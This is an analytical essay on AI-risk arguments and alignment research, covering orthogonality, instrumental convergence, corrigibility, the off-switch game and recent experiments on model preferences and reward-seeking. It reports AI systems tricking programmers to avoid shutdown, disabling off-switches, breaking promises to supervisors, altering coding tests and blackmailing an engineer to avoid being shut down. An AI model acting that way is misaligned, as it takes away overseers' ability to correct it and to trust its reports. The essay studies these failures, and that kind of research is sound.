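3. Human values are complex, so very few possible targets are close to them.
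4. A target that nobody has carefully specified is therefore very unlikely to be a good one.

The concept of an optimization process allows any preference ordering, so an optimizer can, by definition, aim at anything. But to show that engineers could build a powerful mind around every possible ordering, one needs an argument, beyond the definition, that the same planning skills would serve any goal.

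The concept also helps explain why a powerful optimizer needs a good target. Such a process leaves little to chance, so anything its target omits will survive only by luck or because it happens to be useful for reaching the target. The concept does not settle whether a real AI would become that powerful.

The claim that human values are complex needs evidence about humans. Yudkowsky's example of ten commandments substituting for hundreds of drives illustrates the claim but does not prove it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tried to supply the evidence. They imagined an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral theory people give it, exactly and forever. If people tell it to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience. If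 they tell it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If they tell it to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire their brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm also cite neuroscience research that describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine that maximised pleasure could add this gloss to one easily produced experience and neglect the rest of life. These examples are good evidence that short formulas leave out much of what people care about, but weaker evidence that a machine could not learn a complicated target from people, which is what Yudkowsky wanted the AI in his 2004 proposal to do.

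The conclusion also depends on how the AI gets its target. Suppose that a good target requires 1,000 independent yes-or-no details, and that a mistake in any of them would ruin it. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Chance of getting each detail right | Chance of getting all 1,000 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 99% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.99% | about 90% |

The number of possible targets is the same in every row, but the result goes from practically impossible to likely. The details may not be independent either, since a learner that understands why people value one thing may get many related things right. The rarity of good targets is therefore a strong argument against picking a target almost blindly, but a much weaker one against using a process that selects for good targets.

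### The global-risk chapter

Yudkowsky (2006) made the case for a general audience in his draft chapter for the Oxford volume on global catastrophes. He began with anthropomorphism, which he thought people fall into without noticing. Humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and this fails for anything with a different kind of mind.

He cited a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Other subjects heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They made the same mistake, though less often.

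People may keep assuming that an alien mind would share human tastes even after someone points out the mistake. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. If a critic objects that an insect would prefer other insects, the illustrator can answer that an advanced alien would see how nice soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky replied that the alien might be able to do this but would have no reason to want to. People make the same mistake as the illustrator when they expect a superintelligence with strange goals to discover better ones and adopt them.

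The chapter already uses the map showing humans as a tiny dot among possible minds, and it puts natural selection outside the region of minds. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, so he saw no basis for predicting what "AIs" in general will do.

Yudkowsky called one common error the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy: a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out whether the superintelligence's goals would lead it to build them. Pessimists make the same mistake when they conclude that an AI will wipe out humanity because it could, as do optimists who conclude that it will cure diseases.

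Yudkowsky also found the fallacy in an objection to his own work. People told him that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its code to remove any constraint. He answered that being able to change its goals does not give an AI a motive to change them. He said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he did not want people to die.

Yudkowsky admitted that treating ability and motive as separate parts of a mind is itself a little anthropomorphic. He then introduced optimization processes so he could ask where a system steers the future without assuming it has motives.

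The practical question became how to choose one powerful optimization process "whose beneficial effects can legitimately be asserted". This doesn't require showing that AIs in general will be kind. Similarly, no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, yet engineers make chips that multiply correctly because they choose designs they understand.

The chapter also argues that an AI could become powerful quickly. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission set off others. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, one improvement produces a total of:

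1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

At an average of 1.0006, the expected total has no limit, so a tiny change in the average can make an enormous difference. The arithmetic supports the possibility of a sudden jump, but neither it nor the concept of optimization can show whether AI research will cross the threshold, or whether the average will stay above 1 as improvements become harder to find.

### Hibbard and the smiling faces

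The chapter distinguishes philosophical failure at Friendly AI, in which programmers try to build the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which their code does not do what they think it does. Yudkowsky's main example of technical failure was Hibbard's 2001 plan to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether the trained recogniser would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence built around it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

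Yudkowsky compared this to a story about an army project to detect hidden tanks. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on another 100. It classified them all correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He warned that the story might not be true, but the reasoning does not depend on whether it is. If the cloudy photographs are the ones with tanks, a tank detector and a cloud detector both get 100 out of 100, so the test gives no evidence about which one the researchers built.

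In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one kind of neural network. He also found the scenario contradictory, because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. Earlier in the exchange, Hibbard had written that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise human expressions better than any human. In a 2004 revision of his proposal, expressions of human agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would reinforce its actions.

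Yudkowsky answered that a planet-sized network trained on the same photographs would have made the same mistake. When the examples fit two concepts, more computing power does not help a network determine which one the trainers meant. Asking for human agreement raises the same problem, because the machine must then learn to tell real agreement from an imitation of it.

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2008 in *Magical Categories*, where he quoted Hibbard's complaint that Yudkowsky had assumed an implementation too poor to make distinctions that are trivial for people. People shown a molecular smiley know at once that they don't want it to count as a smile. Yudkowsky argued that this judgement depends on what they value, so a machine cannot learn it just by studying the shapes of faces.

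Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell smiling people from tiny smiley faces. He could also reasonably say that trainers would include the smiley faces as negative examples. But as Yudkowsky had told him in 2006, seeing the difference would not make the AI care about it, and a fixed recogniser that responds to both would still reward it for making pictures. Adding examples helps with the cases trainers foresee, but a superintelligence might create others.

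That makes the failure possible, but Yudkowsky did not show that it was likely under Hibbard's plan. He had little evidence about how a much better learner would generalise from a wide range of human examples. He also assumed that the training would stop mattering once the AI became powerful enough to produce new kinds of smiles and resist correction. Hibbard's later proposal, which keeps learning from human agreement, is less exposed to this danger while people can still correct the machine.

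### Omohundro and Bostrom

The abstract argument applies to an AI that works nothing like a human brain or the goal system of 2001. It doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious, has emotions or resents its makers. Muehlhauser and Helm valued this enough to replace "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", a term that doesn't imply the machine is honest. They thought people associate intelligence with other good qualities, and mentioned an AI researcher who cited the lower crime rate among people with high IQs as evidence that machines might be more moral than humans.

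However, a bad target is not necessarily dangerous. An AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand might leave people alone. To explain why it might not, writers on AI risk pointed to the means that many different goals share.

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems would come to resemble the rational agents of von Neumann's economics. He predicted that they would have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them, and wrote that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design". His argument starts with systems that seek goals, so it supports a narrower claim than "any design".

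In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) later divided the argument into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any final goal can in principle go with almost any degree of intelligence. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. He thought the thesis could hold even for an "optimization process" so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires. The thesis provided the support needed for the claim that an optimizer could be aimed anywhere. It concerns what is possible, and Bostrom did not say that every combination would be equally easy to build.

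His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- staying in existence
- keeping its final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi could benefit from more computers, and people might get in its way or be made of matter it could use. Bostrom allowed that an agent might not always preserve its goals or seek more knowledge and intelligence. It might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, avoid learning things if it valued ignorance, or have little use for more intelligence if it could rely on expert advice.

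Even a modest goal may not limit an AI's use of resources. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check that it had counted correctly. Suppose it starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having made a mistake, and each check finds and fixes 90% of any remaining mistakes. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009. If checking has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. If each check instead has a downside equal to a millionth of the value of success, the fourth is not worthwhile. Bostrom's example therefore depends on his condition that the AI has no better alternative, which a designer might be able to change.

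### Whether the argument covers most possible AIs

Some readers on LessWrong thought the phrase "powerful optimization process" assumed too much about intelligence. A system can be very good at solving problems without trying to change the world. A program that proves theorems searches an enormous space for a small target, but it ranks possible proofs rather than possible futures of the world. It may have no representation of its own computer or of the people who could switch it off. If most possible intelligences are like this, an argument about machines that steer the world applies to only a small fraction of them.

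Yudkowsky's own account of possible minds strengthens the objection. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he called asking what "AIs" will do a trick question, because it treats all AIs as a natural class. If AIs have so little in common, it is hard to say that most of them would be dangerous without deciding how likely each design is.

A defender can reply that one intelligence powerful enough to steer the world is enough for the argument, even if most possible intelligences would not do so. People also have practical reasons to build such a machine, since a system that carries out plans is more useful for many purposes than one that only answers questions. In his chapter, Yudkowsky warned against claims about all possible minds and asked how to choose one safely, so the objection does not affect that part of it. But the reply makes the claim depend on what developers are likely to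 build and how much control they give it, which no one can infer from the concept of optimization. It also leaves open the option of building useful systems with narrow targets.

### Whether different goals lead to the same danger

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a strong enough version of it. He distinguishes three claims:

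- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but Bostrom's definition only goes from the first to the second. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might similarly value power without being willing to sacrifice humanity for it.

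Defenders often answer that a misaligned AI would not care enough about people to hold back. Thorstad replies that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned. The argument requires a much more serious misalignment, in which the AI places far too little weight on human disempowerment or cares so much about something else that achieving it could outweigh the harm.

He doubts that modern AI would misunderstand its instructions that badly. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. The answer weakens the idea that programmers would have to write out human values one by one, because the model had learned a great deal about them from text. But Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard still applies, because a system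 that knows what people would object to will not necessarily be guided by that knowledge when it has power.

Other researchers have tried to prove that agents seek power. Thorstad examines a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which defines the power of a state *s* as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the state now, V*(s) is the total reward the agent can earn from there if it acts as well as possible, and γ is how much it values each later step compared with the one before. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well under many possible goals.

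In a small example of the theorem, a very patient agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and remain in room A or room B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six orders. In four of them, the best reward is in one of the rooms, so the agent does better by staying on. Its power is about 2.67 if it stays on and 2 if it shuts down. The theorem generalises this advantage of having more options.

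Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. The result might explain why an AI that was already trying to take over would resist being switched off, but not why it would try to take over. He also shows that the counting can easily change. If a designer replaces the shutdown state with a sealed "Dreamland" of eight linked states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep, the best reward falls in Dreamland in eight cases out of ten, so most possible agents would go there and stay.

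A defender could say that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as nearly the same and not care how many there were. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this reply abandons the method that produced the original result. Counting possible rewards does not show which rewards a trained agent is likely to have. Someone who can help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. The harmful options outnumber the kind one, but that does not make an ordinary person likely to choose one of them.

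Yudkowsky also relies on counting when he infers from the small number of good targets that the chance of hitting one is low, so this objection applies to his argument too. His defenders need evidence that the ways people build AI tend to miss the target, and that the misses are serious enough to matter. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for catastrophe are unproven and need stronger support given the policy attention they receive. He does not show that the ways people build AI will hit the target.

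## What the abstraction left out about how a mind holds its goals

The idea of an optimization process describes a system by the outcomes it reaches, so it does not explain how a machine gets its goals. People need to know this to judge whether the usual ways of building AI would give it the goals they intend. *Creating Friendly AI* described how an AI would represent its goals, learn them from its programmers and let the programmers correct them. Yudkowsky later gave up most of that account without replacing it, and he said in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that he was not discussing the technical side.

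Yudkowsky had a good reason to leave the mechanism out: he wanted to say what a very capable machine would do, whatever was inside it. If two delivery robots reach the same house whichever roads are closed, a neighbour who wants to keep parcels away from that house can ignore that one plans its route on a map and the other has learned by habit which way to turn at each corner. A warning about one design would have stopped applying once engineers chose another, and nobody builds today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, out of supergoals and subgoals.

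The robots' owner does need to know the difference to send them to a different house. The first robot may only need a new destination on its map. The second has no stored destination to change, so the owner has to retrain it corner by corner. After 2008, researchers returned to the problem of changing a machine's goals, first with mathematics and later with experiments on trained models.

### Corrigibility

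Yudkowsky returned to the problem of AIs refusing correction in a report with three co-authors, which MIRI announced in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014). The published version, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have reasons to resist by default. Such an AI lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. Any new AI it builds must be corrigible too.

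This is the problem Yudkowsky illustrated in 2001 with the goal G3, restated for any expected utility maximizer. It arises even if the agent learns that its programmers intended a different goal.

The paper studies a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. It asks for a utility function that meets five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.
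- It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it does its normal work.

The simplest approach is to give the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose its work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By doing its work slightly worse, so that it is worth only 9, the agent can either trick them into a 10% chance of pressing or provoke them into a 90% chance. These numbers are only an illustration. The expected utilities depend on the value of shutting down:

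| Value of shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Trick them into not pressing | Provoke them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent that values shutting down too little tricks the programmers to avoid it, while one that values it too much provokes them into shutting it down, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of both results. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that the results follow directly from expected utility maximization, not from anything special about shutdown. This favours the more abstract picture, since the 2001 book described the same conflict but did not show how large an incentive would cause it.

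When the two values match, the agent does not interfere with the programmers. But it is indifferent to the button rather than cooperative, so it has no reason to keep the button working if the button matters only when someone presses it. None of the proposals in the paper met all the conditions.

Soares and colleagues also considered penalties for deception, but objected that an agent that still gained from misleading its programmers would look for methods the penalty did not cover. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

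In 2015, Yudkowsky and his co-authors were just as doubtful about making the agent uncertain of its utility function, which had been the first layer of his 2001 design. They gave the example of an AI that tries to maximize people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Ideally, they wrote, the system would somehow understand that it might be flawed, but they were "not even close" to expressing this formally. In the 2001 design, causal validity semantics was supposed to provide that understanding. By 2015, they could state the simpler part of the problem exactly but had not solved the hardest part.

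### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, relied more heavily on uncertainty. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the group introduced in 2016, a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows what that utility is. The robot has to learn about it from what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They described their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues. Their use of uncertainty also resembles external reference semantics, but that does not show that they took the idea from Yudkowsky's book.

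The robot in the game is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it does 20 worth of harm. If the person always decides correctly, the expected utilities are:

- Act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
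- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is fully rational, because such a person stops the action only when it would do harm. Waiting is strictly better if, by the robot's estimate, the action could be either good or bad.

The robot waits because the person's choice gives it information. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 and the robot would act at once. That information distinguishes being switched off by a person from being switched off by lightning. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in 2001, when he described an AI that asked its programmers about Friendliness because their answer would improve its chance of choosing correctly.

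But people make mistakes, and some make a lot of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. Suppose the person in the earlier example makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

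Waiting is better than acting at once, which is worth 1, as long as the person is wrong less than about 46% of the time. But a robot that is certain what the person wants will wait only for someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people who reason imperfectly. A robot dealing with them will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about their preferences.

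### When the robot has nothing left to learn

A robot that learns from people gradually loses this uncertainty. Suppose the robot in the example watches the person until it is nearly sure that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is good, according to the robot | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
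| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.99% | 9.997 | 9.999 | 0.02% |

In the last row, the robot will overrule anyone it expects to make more than two mistakes in 10,000 decisions. This is the problem of "fully updated deference". The AI defers because people know something it does not, and once it has learned all it can from them, it has no further reason to defer.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as MIRI's response to Russell's group. In its example, people think they have built an AI that pursues their preferences, but the AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to learn which colours people like. It has no uncertainty about making paperclips, so people's objections to them give it no information relevant to its goal.

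A defender of uncertainty can reply that an AI that has learned what people really want no longer needs correction. On this view, the paperclips only show that its designers gave it a bad procedure for learning. That is fair, but it means the designers have to get the procedure right. Many researchers wanted corrigibility as a safeguard in case the designers got it wrong, and uncertainty inside a faulty procedure does not provide that safeguard.

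Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in 2001. He warned that numbers that rise and fall with the programmers' messages may not be probabilities about Friendliness, and that an AI might end up pursuing whatever adjusts those numbers. The paperclip AI has a similar fault, because its uncertainty is genuine but concerns the wrong thing. He also foresaw that a superintelligence might predict everything its programmers could say, so their words would give it no new information. To solve this, he proposed that the AI treat its own way of learning as something its programmers might have got wrong, but he never worked out how to build that.

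### Optimizing and being optimized

These models assume that programmers can write a utility function, or a set of possible ones, into the machine. Modern developers mostly train their systems instead, using a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve the network's score. Training steers towards a small set of networks that score well, so it is an optimization process in Yudkowsky's sense. The resulting network may be another optimization process with a different target, or not one at all.

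*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designers did the searching. If training produces a network that does search, the paper calls the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer. Developers then have to choose a good objective for training and also make sure that the network adopts it, rather than a different objective that leads to equally good scores in training.

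Soares and colleagues mention an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, tried to evolve a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Although the algorithm found this circuit by searching, the circuit itself did not search for a signal.

Yudkowsky's definition depends on outcomes, so it does not separate these cases as clearly. For example, researchers trained an AI to play a game by rewarding it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right. Until someone moved the coin, an observer could not have told whether the AI was after the coin or the right-hand end, and its optimization power would have been the same either way.

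Yudkowsky already had an example of one optimization process producing another with different goals, since evolution had produced human intelligence. Using the same term for a process and the optimizer it produces makes it easy to discuss the goals of "the optimizer" without saying whether this means the training process or the trained system.

### Language models and utility functions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe language models' choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, and presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of wording.

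A model does not always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If the average utility of *x* is 1 higher than that of *y* and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

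The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

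Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more likely to rank such a future low if the original preference was strong. This resembles the AI that wanted to keep G3, but Mazeika's team noted that the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

One of their most striking results was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, it favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it.

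Khan and colleagues tested only one model and calculated scores by averaging ratings instead of deriving exchange rates. GPT-4o's developers may also have trained it to express neutrality, which would hide a bias that a forced choice reveals. Mazeika and colleagues had said that the model might deny any preference if asked directly. The ranking therefore depends on the form of the question, and neither experiment shows which answer would guide the model's actions.

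Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models to do better work. They first repeated the basic result with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used for fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prize.

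The entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. Other changes to the instructions did affect the quality of the work:

| Entries compared | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for extra effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
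| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could recognise it. The prizes also had some effect, since harmful causes made the work worse. The models may still not have believed in the sponsor, or their preferences may affect which action they take but not how well they write. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes other recent research in which models closely agreed in their stated values but often did not act in line with them.

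A goal system in the 2001 sense has to rank outcomes and pass their desirability on to actions. Mazeika and colleagues found that models rank outcomes consistently, but Zhou and Ackerman found that the ranking did not carry over to the quality of the models' work. To describe both a model's choices and its effort, a utility function has to cover the two together, and then it no longer explains why the model ranks one outcome above another but works equally hard for both.

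### What a model learns from its grader

Another group studied whether training teaches models to do what their developers want or to seek high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their work. These aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. In the other copy's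 documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished.

In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

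The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar pattern in a test of falsifying official reports. The late version also sided with the grader more often than the early one on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The models changed much less in how they handled conflicts between users, company leaders and European law, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

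As a check, the team tested models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had rewarded for passing coding tests. These models had learned to cheat by altering the tests. One shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Another shifted by only 15, up from 2.

This is good evidence that, during that run, behaviour came to depend more on beliefs about the grader. But it was one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The team also had to try many versions of the documents before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

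Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on beliefs about it. Earning a high reward is not enough, since a model can do so without any concept of reward. Their definition therefore depends on what happens inside the model, as in the 2001 book, although they measure reward-seeking through behaviour.

They also note that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or only as a way to avoid modification or gain influence. In Yudkowsky's older terms, approval could be a supergoal or a subgoal. The test does not distinguish the two, and both models would look like the same optimizer to someone who saw only the results of supervised work. The difference could matter a great deal once graders stop watching, because a model that wanted approval only to protect another goal would then have no reason to keep pleasing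 them.

### Training with reasons

In the 2001 design, the AI was supposed to learn why its programmers held their views, so that it could judge cases they had never mentioned. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They had found that older Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time on three such tests.

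They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, about 85 million tokens (short pieces of text), it fell to about 1%.

A much smaller set of 3 million tokens worked just as well, although its examples did not put the AI in a dilemma. In them, a user faced an ethical problem and the AI gave advice, which Claude had revised to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour than models trained on dilemmas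 close to the test.

These results support Yudkowsky's view that an AI learns more from reasons than from a list of correct decisions, but they don't show that Claude now acts for those reasons. The reasons in the training examples were Claude's explanations to users, and a model could learn to write good explanations without relying on them. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. They took this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character they were trying to teach.

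The approach also has a weakness that Yudkowsky's design was meant to avoid. He wanted an AI that could use its programmers' reasons to find mistakes in what they had taught it. The experiments measured whether Claude behaved as Anthropic intended, but did not test whether it could recognise a mistake in the constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledged that alignment training does not always carry over to new situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas close to the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. The experiments mainly used small and medium-sized models, and the researchers said they did not fully understand why several of their methods worked.
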